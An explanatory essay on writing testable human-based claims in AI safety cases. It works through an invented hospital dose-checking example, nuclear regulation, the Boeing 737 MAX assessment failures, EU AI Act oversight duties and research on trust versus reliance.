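# Safety cases that depend on how people perceive and respond to an AI

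## What a safety case is, and when its claims are about people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and defence contractors have written them for decades, usually before a major decision such as whether to start up a plant. The developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for faults in it, and a regulator or a board decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, developers in industries such as energy and transport had mostly assured safety by following design rules, and critics objected that this gave them little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Interest has since spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

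Most claims in a typical safety case are about the machine, but some are about the people around it, for example that a user will understand a warning, doubt a wrong answer or press the stop button in time. Claims about people need different evidence, because testing the machine alone cannot show what people will do with it.

### The parts of a safety case

Take a hypothetical hospital, with invented numbers. An AI proposes drug doses, and a pharmacist approves or changes each one before it reaches a patient. The AI makes a dangerous error in 1 dose in 200. The hospital will accept at most 1 dose in 10,000 reaching a patient dangerously wrong. In three lines, the safety case might run:

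- Claim: at most 1 dose in 10,000 reaches a patient dangerously wrong.
- Argument: the AI makes a dangerous error in 1 dose in 200, and the pharmacist misses no more than 1 in 50 of those errors.
- Evidence: results from running the AI on past prescriptions, and from a trial in which pharmacists reviewed its doses.

The claim is a statement about an outcome. "We tested the AI with the best available methods" does not qualify, because a well-tested system can still be dangerous. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to believe the claim, usually by breaking a large claim into smaller ones. Evidence can be anything that bears on those smaller claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists user studies alongside red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Buhl and colleagues add that a case must state its scope. If the hospital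 moves the AI to a children's ward, the old case no longer covers it. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so a reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Suppose the pharmacists in the trial knew that researchers were timing them and took longer over each dose than they do on a busy ward. The trial results may be accurate, but there is now reason to doubt that they apply to the ward. The hospital can respond with new evidence, change the system or settle for a weaker claim.

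Small doubts about the parts of an argument quickly add up to a larger doubt about its conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks that had seven components. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. Their calculation assumed that the components were independent and that all of them had to hold. Arguments with several separate lines of support may not need such high confidence in each component. The dosing argument has only one line of support, so if the claim about the pharmacist fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

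Some critics think safety cases give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### Claims about people

The statement that the pharmacist misses no more than 1 in 50 dangerous errors is a human-based safety claim, which is a claim that a person will do, notice or understand something that safety depends on. The term comes from UK nuclear regulation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its test for such claims in its guide for inspectors, *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022). An action is "substantiated" when evidence shows that it is feasible and sufficiently reliable.

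A task is feasible if a competent person could do it at all. Under ONR's principles, an operator can count an action as part of a safety measure only if staff have enough time, adequate information for diagnosing the fault and suitable training, and, at existing plants, written procedures that they follow. A pharmacist who has ten seconds to check each dose and cannot see the patient's kidney results cannot do the task, however conscientious they are. Reliability is how often people do a task that is feasible. With plenty of time and the kidney results one click away, the same pharmacist may open them for only one patient in three. The nuclear guide also describes "human-system dependence", a hazard familiar from AI, in which people rely so heavily on automated protection that they no longer perform their own part reliably enough.

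Claims about people fall into three kinds, and they call for different evidence.

Comprehension is a person's ability to correctly say or show what a message, limit or output means for what they should do. For example, a translation app might label its translation of a restaurant's allergy notice "low confidence". The safety claim is that a diner with a nut allergy will take this to mean they should ask the staff before ordering. A diner who thinks the label refers to the phone signal has not understood it, even if they can read it aloud.

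Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, whereas reliance is what a person does with the output. Suppose a forager photographs a mushroom and an app identifies it as edible. The forager's rating of the app reflects trust, but safety depends on whether the forager eats the mushroom when the app is wrong, which would be overreliance. A survey can show an improvement even when people's decisions are no more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for mistakes in the work of an AI that operates a computer. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

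Compliance means following a warning, instruction or limit on use. Suppose an employer tells staff never to paste customer records into a chatbot. An employee can understand the rule and agree with it, but still break it when rushing to finish a report.

The hospital's case contains all three. The pharmacist has to know what the AI's "outside usual range" flag means, reject a wrong dose even though the AI proposed it, and open the kidney results when the procedure calls for them.

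### Why tests of the AI alone cannot settle them

Two numbers determine how many dangerous doses get through:

rate of dangerous doses reaching patients = the AI's dangerous error rate × the miss rate

The miss rate is the share of the AI's dangerous errors that the person responsible fails to catch. In 10,000 doses, the hypothetical AI makes 50 dangerous errors, and the hospital's limit allows one through. The pharmacist must catch the other 49, which is a miss rate of 2%. The hospital can learn the error rate by running the AI on old prescriptions without a pharmacist, but it can learn the miss rate only by watching pharmacists work with the AI. Similarly, Bean and colleagues had members of the public use a chatbot as a medical assistant, in a study that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists.

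The formula is exact only if the miss rate refers to the errors that this AI makes in this setting. Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers placed seeded errors, meaning deliberately wrong outputs, among an AI's ratings of teaching videos to see whether expert reviewers would catch them. The experts caught 44% overall, but only 29% of errors that were two points off, compared with 55% of those four points off. The hospital would therefore learn little about subtle overdoses from a miss rate measured on glaring ones. The formula also leaves out doses that the AI gets right and the pharmacist changes for the worse, which a full case would have to count separately.

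The miss rate can also change when the error rate does. Suppose a new version of the AI makes dangerous errors in only 5 doses out of 10,000, a tenth as many as before. If the pharmacist still misses 2% of them, a tenth as many dangerous doses get through. If the pharmacist relaxes and misses 20%, one dangerous dose in 10,000 gets through, the same as before. If the pharmacist misses 40%, two get through, and the hospital is more dangerous than it was with the older version.

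This can happen even when workers are not lazy. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who knows the AI's true error rate and keeps checking only while that saves time overall. An error takes κ minutes to find on average, and the chance of missing it after V minutes of checking is e^(−V/κ). Repairing a caught error takes R minutes, and dealing with a missed one later takes c minutes. If the AI's error rate is above κ/(c − R), a worker who minimises total minutes lets errors through at a rate of κ/(c − R). Within that range, improving the AI shortens the checking but does not change the rate of escaped errors. Once the AI's error rate falls below κ/(c − R), the worker minimises total minutes by not checking at all.

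Under the model, the pharmacist must check each dose for about 3.9κ to miss only 1 error in 50, as the hospital asks. If a wrong dose takes half a minute to find on average (another invented figure), that is about two minutes per dose, even though 199 doses in 200 contain nothing dangerous. That much checking is worthwhile only if missing an error is worse than catching it by the equivalent of about 10,000κ, or some 83 hours of work. A dangerous overdose is surely worse than that for the patient. Whether a pharmacist with a queue at the counter gives it that much weight is an empirical question, and Lijo's own experiment does not help answer it because the checker there was an AI model.

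Studies of people mostly support the same conclusion, though less firmly than the model might suggest. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), online participants looked for a letter T among L-like shapes, with help from a simulated AI that drew a box around its suggested target. The AI was right on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group. Sometimes it boxed an L in an image that had no T, an error that anyone could spot by looking inside the box. People working with the 95% AI spotted this error significantly less often than people working with the 50% AI, who almost always did. However, each person in the 95% group saw only two such images, and in a larger follow-up comparing AIs that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the decline was too small to be statistically significant.

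In the same study, when the AI failed to mark a T that was there, people found it less often than participants in a separate experiment who had no AI. So a hospital could not assume that a pharmacist who catches 98% of wrong doses when working alone will catch 98% of the AI's wrong doses.

In an older experiment cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people also caught more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people working by hand. One likely reason is that people who have seen an aid make a mistake check its advice more, according to research cited in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026). A pharmacist who approves 200 doses a day encounters about one dangerous error a day from the original AI, and one every ten working days from the improved version. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as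 least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks and their shift is nearly over, as is common in a hospital pharmacy in the afternoon.

*Transparent systems, opaque results*, however, concludes from research on diagnostic automation that people generally rely on a system more as it improves, but by less than the improvement warrants. If that holds for dose checking, the miss rate would rise, but not enough to cancel the whole gain from a better AI. The evidence that the miss rate rises is fairly strong, but the size of the increase is not well established, so a hospital that upgrades its AI has to measure the rate again.

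### Who asks for such arguments

In the UK, a nuclear site licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects that case to analyse what people contribute. Medical device regulators want evidence that the intended users can carry out critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Testing the product alone is not enough in either field, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) urges AI developers to recognise the same point.

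Frontier developers' own policies call for similar arguments. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a supplemental safety case for a model that reaches a "critical capability level", a threshold at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, committed to general release only if a corporate governance body approves that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not cause catastrophic harm, and it commits Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports. These policies are mainly about what models can do and how to contain them, but some of the safeguards depend on people. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming faulted its reliance on human oversight.

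Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, a term psychologists use more broadly for favouring an automated system's output over other information, including one's own checks.

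Several of these duties correspond closely to claims about comprehension and reliance, but the one on automation bias requires only that overseers be enabled to stay aware of it. A maker could cover the subject in a training session and never find out how many errors the overseers miss. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the provision because it is hard to enforce and because the law's focus on the maker neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

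Article 14 does not yet apply. An amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, the original date was 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. This group includes medical devices, as the National Law Review notes, and software that proposes drug doses would probably count as one. The duty could still change before it applies to such software. According to the Future of Privacy Forum think tank's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amended Act has the Commission adopt further rules on which requirements it may limit for these products.

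## Finding the human responses an argument assumes

The hospital's argument explicitly relies on the pharmacist, but other arguments rely on people without mentioning them. For example, "The system flags low-confidence outputs" mentions only the software, yet a flag protects people only if someone sees it, knows what it means and acts on it. A reviewer can ask for evidence for these assumptions only after someone has written them down.

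The safer way to find the human responses an argument assumes is to start from the hazards. A close reading of the argument will miss some responses, because its writer mentions only the ones they thought of.

### From a hazard to a list of responses

Choose one way the system could cause harm and follow it forward until the harm happens or somebody prevents it. Wherever a person has to step in, write down what they must:

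- notice: the cue that something needs attention, and whatever else is competing for attention at that moment
- understand: what the cue means for this patient, flight or customer
- decide: the choice that keeps people safe, and any pressure towards a different one
- do: the action that removes the danger, and the sign that it has worked.

The analyst then writes down how long the four steps take and how long the person has. Medical device makers do something similar, called use-related risk analysis. In the nuclear guide, ONR expects an operator to specify a similar list of steps, covering how a person detects the need for action, decides to act and confirms that the action has been effective. ONR inspectors also look for a comparison between the time a task takes and the time available.

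ONR adds five questions for checking whether people could carry out such a measure: what needs to be achieved; who does it or helps; when it must start and finish, and what prompts it; where it happens; and how it is done, and with what equipment. "Staff will monitor the chatbot's answers" leaves almost all of these questions unanswered, since it doesn't specify a named person, prompt, deadline or tool.

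A safety argument usually depends on more people than the one nearest the harm. ONR also asks about mistakes that start a fault and mistakes people make beforehand, such as maintenance errors that leave safety equipment unable to work. In the hospital, a technician might load an out-of-date drug list into the AI, or a nurse might type a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. ONR's principles also cover managers and directors who never touch the equipment. For example, whoever sets the pharmacy's staffing levels affects how long each check can take.

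A response can be perfectly specific and still be beyond the person who has to make it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed that someone overseeing an AI is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can change what the system does, or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option".
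- Epistemic access: they know enough to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: they can choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk. A recruiter who has to correct an AI's unfair rankings, but also has to invite only the top-ranked candidates, has a conflict.

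An engineering analysis can easily leave out overseers' intentions, which often depend on the employer. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who have to file a report whenever they overrule the AI may let an output stand because they cannot easily explain their objection. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers cannot rule out bad intentions, but more motivating work could make good ones more likely.

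The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient. The conditions are therefore much more useful for finding missing claims than for proving them. For example, a pharmacist who appears to meet all four might still miss 1 error in 10.

### The procedure applied to dose checking

Suppose the AI proposes a standard dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, for a patient whose kidneys began to fail yesterday. The dose would suit most patients, so the "outside usual range" flag stays off, but in this patient the drug would build up to a dangerous level. (This example and the hospital's figures are invented.)

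| Step | What the pharmacist must do | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that this dose needs a closer look, although no flag appears | Most of the day's 200 doses look just like it |
| Understand | Open the kidney results and conclude that the standard dose is too high | The latest result has not reached the pharmacy's screen |
| Decide | Reject the AI's dose | There is a queue at the counter, and every rejection needs a written explanation |
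| Do | Enter a lower dose and confirm that the ward has received it | A nurse has already taken the medicine from the ward cupboard |

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this kind of work error detection. They distinguish it from handover, where a person takes control because the AI has failed or reached its limits. A handover may come with an alarm, but here the pharmacist's only cue is the dose itself.

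The pharmacist also needs enough time to check the doses. At the two minutes per dose estimated earlier, checking 200 doses takes six hours and forty minutes, which leaves an hour and twenty minutes of an eight-hour shift for the telephone, the counter and lunch. The claim about the pharmacist is therefore barely feasible, and nobody has yet measured how reliable the pharmacist is.

Asking the five questions reveals other gaps. "What" has a clear answer, which is to catch at least 49 of every 50 dangerous errors. "Who" is less obvious, and the hospital has to check the night rota to find that an on-call doctor approves doses from home after ten o'clock. "Where" matters too, because the doctor's laptop does not show laboratory results. For "when", the prompt is a new dose in the queue, and the deadline is the moment a nurse can pick up the medicine. For "how", the written procedure requires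 staff to open the kidney results for every drug on a certain list, so somebody has to keep that list up to date.

The pharmacist may also lack causal power. If the ward cupboard unlocks as soon as the AI proposes a dose, the "reject" button may change the record but not what the patient receives. Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The pharmacist's intentions could also be a problem if the hospital ranks its pharmacists by doses approved per hour.

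The argument began with one claim about a pharmacist, but it now includes claims about a nurse, an on-call doctor, a laboratory feed and a list of drugs. The hospital can remove some of these claims instead of proving them. If it keeps the cupboard locked until someone approves the dose, it no longer needs to assume that the nurse will wait. ONR prefers this kind of solution and expects operators to minimise their reliance on human action.

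### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had considered what pilots would need to do if one of the 737 MAX's automatic systems malfunctioned, and had tested the scenario in a simulator. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, examined Boeing's reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

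The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which brought the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

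In assessing what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not, Boeing made four assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
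- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

Given those assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating determines how reliable the equipment has to be. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one may happen no more than about once in a billion, and no single failure may cause it. MCAS could act on a false reading from one sensor, and it did so in both accidents. By these criteria, whether the design was acceptable depended on how pilots would respond. The EU's aviation regulator made the same connection in a statement that FlightGlobal reported, saying that whether the crew's actions work as expected "directly affects the classification".

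In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The trim wheel turned, the controls became heavier and the instruments showed the nose going down. Boeing told the NTSB that it did not simulate a particular cause because it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement whatever its cause. But the test left out the warnings that a false reading from the sensor sets off along with MCAS: the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit.

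Three crews faced all of it at once. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the one that crashed. They countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew worked through three checklists, only one of which was for a runaway stabiliser, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

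On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, a different crew asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude and speed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew kept countering with the trim switches but did not fully offset the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual, instructing pilots who met these symptoms to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines captain partly countered the first nose-down movement and fully countered the second. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, based on the flight data, probably used them. But the aircraft was already out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half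 a minute before impact. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more, the nose began to drop, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Working from preliminary accident reports, the NTSB found that the crews had responded differently from one another and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. It criticised the assessment for not considering how several alerts together would affect a crew's ability to recognise the problem and choose a procedure. It stressed at the time that it was not analysing the pilots' actions.

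Endsley (2019) described further obstacles in *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, testimony to Congress on behalf of a professional society. The manuals left out MCAS, the pilots had no training on it, and no display showed that it was acting. Endsley also disputed a design assumption that pilots respond to alerts within three seconds, because people have to interpret an alarm, and often try to confirm it, before they act.

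Boeing's test made the procedure's first step too easy, because a pilot is likely to notice a trim problem when nothing else is going wrong. The accident crews had to pick out the problem among other alerts, some of which called for different checklists. A list of human responses should therefore start from the cause of the hazard and include everything else that cause sets off.

The pharmacy example has the same problem. Suppose the AI proposes the wrong dose because yesterday's kidney result never reached the hospital's database. The pharmacist's screen uses the same database, so it shows last week's normal result. If researchers seeded errors in a trial but left the patients' records correct, pharmacists could catch errors in the trial that they could not catch at work.

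### The guidance behind the assumptions

Boeing used the same assumptions for the MAX as for all its other models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. The FAA's flight test guide stated the assumption "that the pilot will take immediate action" to relieve such forces. Other FAA guidance let manufacturers assume an appropriate response if, among other conditions, they had designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. It gave no clear direction on what to do about several alerts at once. The NTSB was concerned that other manufacturers might have relied on similar assumptions.

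This does not excuse Boeing's choice of test, because a separate FAA regulation already required alerts to be intelligible in all foreseeable conditions, including when several appear together. But the guidance did allow a manufacturer to assume a pilot's response without testing it under the full set of alerts. As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had concluded that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and that the industry needed better ways to validate assumptions about pilots.

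The NTSB made seven recommendations, all to the FAA. It asked the agency to make Boeing reconsider the MAX assessments with every possible alert included, to require the same for other large aircraft, and to notify foreign regulators. It wanted manufacturers to improve the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations asked for standards for systems that show pilots which of several alerts to deal with first, and for a requirement to install those systems.

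### What the regulator has changed

In August 2024, the FAA replaced its 1988 guidance on safety assessments with *AC 25.1309-1B*. Under the new guidance, manufacturers whose design depends on the crew should verify that the system gives the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that the necessary action can reasonably be expected to succeed in time. They should also consult pilots and human factors specialists as appropriate, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. This guidance overlaps substantially with the notice, understand, decide and do list.

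A weaker form of the old shortcut remains. The analysis may still treat the crew's action as successful, without including a miss rate, if the indications are "considered to be recognizable" and the workload is not excessive. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to quantify the probability of crew error, although the nuclear industry does so routinely.

*System Safety Assessments* (2024), the regulation that accompanied the guidance, lists the NTSB recommendations it addresses, and the seven from 2019 are not among them. For crew errors after a failure, the new guidance refers manufacturers to *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which predates the MAX.

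Congress went further in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, which bars the FAA from certifying a new large aircraft unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about pilots' response times, supported by test data, analysis or other technical validation. However, this requirement takes effect only the day after the FAA issues certain regulations that the 2020 Act called for. A separate provision, in effect since December 2022, requires alerting systems that help crews prioritise their actions, but exempts designs whose makers applied for certification before 27 December 2020.

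The FAA also now requires its evaluations of pilot training for new aircraft to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, from US and foreign carriers, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association published *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), a way of anticipating what qualified crews might do wrong or fail to do. *Validating Assumptions About Pilot Recognition* (Lima, Fernandes and Cardoso Junior, 2024) proposes a method in response to the NTSB.

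Even a required test can be unreliable if the manufacturer influences it. A Senate Commerce Committee report found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the 737 MAX's recertification.

### Phrases that hide a claim

Some of the wording in Boeing's assumptions would look natural in a safety case for an AI product. For example, "readily recognisable" gives no measurement and doesn't specify who has to recognise the problem, how quickly, or among what distractions. A red flag on a screen is readily recognisable to its designer, but it may not be to a user.

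The claim "Trained users will reject unsafe outputs" presents a rule as if it were a prediction. Boeing's fourth assumption did the same with the phrase "shall be followed". A procedure can require an action and training can explain it, but neither shows how often people will do it under pressure. In an experiment Endsley cites, researchers recreated an earlier accident involving automation, and 10 of the 12 pilots made the same error as the original crew.

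"Under normal oversight" could mean that a colleague reads every output or that a manager glances at a chart once a month. Some frontier AI safety cases have a similar premise, "default oversight". Gaube and colleagues point out that an organisation has to assign oversight to particular people and train them, because oversight does not arise by accident.

Sentences that don't say who acts, or whether they act, should also be checked for assumptions about human responses. "Outputs are reviewed before release" doesn't identify the reviewer. "The user can override the system" establishes at most that an override exists, not that people use it when they should.

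When the wording doesn't show whether an argument relies on a human response, a reviewer can imagine that the person does nothing and check whether the conclusion still holds. If it does not, the argument contains a human-based safety claim, even if the text never mentions a person. For example, if the hospital's pharmacist approved everything, 50 dangerous doses in every 10,000 would get through instead of one.

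## Wording claims about comprehension, trust and compliance so they can be tested

Suppose the hospital's safety case contains the sentence "Users will understand the AI's limits." No trial could prove it wrong. If one in ten pharmacists misread a flag, the hospital could answer that most users had understood it, that those who misread it were new to the job, or that it had meant other limits. The writer of a claim has to decide before testing which results would count against it.

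### Six things to specify

A testable claim about people specifies six things. For the hospital, they are:

- Population: everyone who approves doses, which includes the on-call doctors as well as the pharmacists.
- System version: the AI model together with the screen and flags that staff will see, since a change to any of them could change what staff do.
- Setting: the workload, equipment, patient records and mix of errors that staff meet at work.
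- Behaviour: something an observer could record, such as approving a dose. Nobody can observe "understand", "be aware of" or "use appropriately".
- Threshold: how often the behaviour must happen, or how often it may fail to happen.
- Confidence level: how strongly the results must support the claim that the true rate meets the threshold.

Much published research would not match the hospital's claim on the first and third of these. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Twenty recruited novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers, who may not behave like pharmacists. In twenty, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, whereas the hospital's pharmacist sees the AI's dose first. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, chose the decide-first order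 because crowd workers who see the advice straight away may engage less and rely on it too much. A miss rate from such an experiment could therefore be lower than the pharmacy's.

The confidence level matters because a trial can go well by luck. If pharmacists miss 2 of 100 seeded errors, the observed miss rate is 2%, but a true rate of 6% would give a result that good about one time in twenty. The hospital could not yet claim a true rate of 2% or less with 95% confidence. A larger trial would reduce the effect of luck, but the hospital would still need a separate argument that the trial resembled the ward.

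### Deriving the threshold from the hazard

It is tempting to pick a round number, such as catching 95% of errors. With 50 dangerous errors in every 10,000 doses, a pharmacist who did that would still let 2.5 of them through. The threshold has to come from the harm that the hospital is prepared to accept, as its 2% limit on the miss rate does:

1/200 × miss rate ≤ 1/10,000, so miss rate ≤ 2%

This calculation treats the AI's error rate as known. If the true rate were 1 in 150, the highest acceptable miss rate would fall to 1.5%, so a hospital that is unsure of the error rate should use the pessimistic end of its estimate. The calculation also assigns the whole allowance of 1 in 10,000 to errors the pharmacist misses. If the hospital reserves half of it for correct doses that a pharmacist wrongly changes, the miss rate may be at most 1% at the original error rate.

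The thresholds for the other claims follow from the 2% limit on the miss rate. For example, one rule requires staff to open the kidney results before approving certain drugs. Suppose half of the AI's dangerous errors show up only in those results, and staff who skip them miss all of those errors. Skipping the check 4% of the time would then add 2 percentage points to the miss rate, reaching the limit before staff make any other mistake. The hospital might instead tolerate skipping 1% of the time, which would add half a point and leave 1.5 points for everything else.

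For comprehension, suppose 30 people share the dose checking equally, and one of them takes the absence of a flag to mean that a dose is safe. If that person misses every unflagged error as a result, up to 3.3% of all errors could get through. The hospital needs every checker to understand what a missing flag means, and with only 30 people it can test them all. The maker of the translation app needs its "low confidence" label to make sense to any diner with a nut allergy, but it can only test a sample of them.

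The table turns a vague claim of each kind into a testable one. The version number and rota size are invented, like the hospital's other figures.

| Kind | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | "Users will understand what the flag means." | "Before using version 3, each of the 30 people on the approval rota sees an unflagged dose of a kidney-cleared drug on their usual screen. All 30 explain that the dose may still be unsafe and that they must check the kidney results." |
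| Trust | "Pharmacists will trust the AI appropriately." | "When people on the approval rota review version 3's doses on their usual screens and at their usual workload, they approve at most 2% of the dangerously wrong ones (95% confidence)." |
| Compliance | "Staff will follow the checking procedure." | "When version 3 proposes a drug on the kidney list, people on the approval rota open the latest kidney results before approving it at least 99% of the time, on both day and night shifts (95% confidence)." |

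The comprehension claim has no confidence level because the hospital tests everyone it applies to. It deliberately covers only the last of the three conditions that Gaube and colleagues give for monitoring an AI: the relevant information is available, people detect it, and they interpret it correctly. A question about a flag draws attention to the flag, so the answer is evidence only of interpretation. The hospital needs separate evidence that staff notice the relevant information during a shift.

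### Why a trust score is the wrong target

The strong wording for trust does not mention trust. It would be much easier to give staff a questionnaire and require an average score of, say, 5 out of 7.

The most widely used trust questionnaire, from 2000, goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale. People rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) validated it for AI and produced a three-statement version for studies that need to measure trust repeatedly. Other questionnaires measure a person's general propensity to trust technology. *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2025) introduced a questionnaire with five statements about trust in such advice and five about distrust.

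An earlier review counted 30 trust scales, and they are not interchangeable. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) concluded that two established scales measure different things. The designers of the 2000 scale treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, but in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) argue that the two are distinct and worth measuring separately.

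Trust scores predict people's stated intentions well. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 540 people in two studies read short descriptions of AI applications, such as a self-driving car. Statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in how willing people said they were to use each application, though participants did not have to use any of them.

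The link between trust and behaviour is much weaker. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) averaged the correlations from earlier experiments and got 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At that level, differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in how much people depended on automation. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review, also found a low average. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it, so a trust survey taken after an upgrade could exaggerate the change in behaviour.

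A trust questionnaire designed for the task correlates more strongly with whether people follow an AI's advice. Kopka and colleagues gave 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or look after themselves. They then saw an AI's advice and chose again. Among those who had initially disagreed with the AI, the correlation between trust and switching to its answer was 0.37 for the health questionnaire, 0.26 for the 2000 scale and 0.09 for general propensity to trust. Kopka and colleagues recommend also measuring behaviour wherever possible.

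Ranes, Vogl and Atchley's *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025) found no link between trust and reliance among 17 US military aviators in a simulator, although a modest link could easily go undetected in so small a sample. The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was higher. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in an AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted whether people followed the AI, and the link was weak.

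The best counter-evidence comes from a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026). People who trusted the AI more were moderately more likely to follow its recommendation (a correlation of 0.43) and less likely to use the underlying evidence (−0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Trust scores therefore give some indication of whether people check the AI's claims, and the hospital could reasonably treat a sharp rise in trust as a reason to measure the miss rate again.

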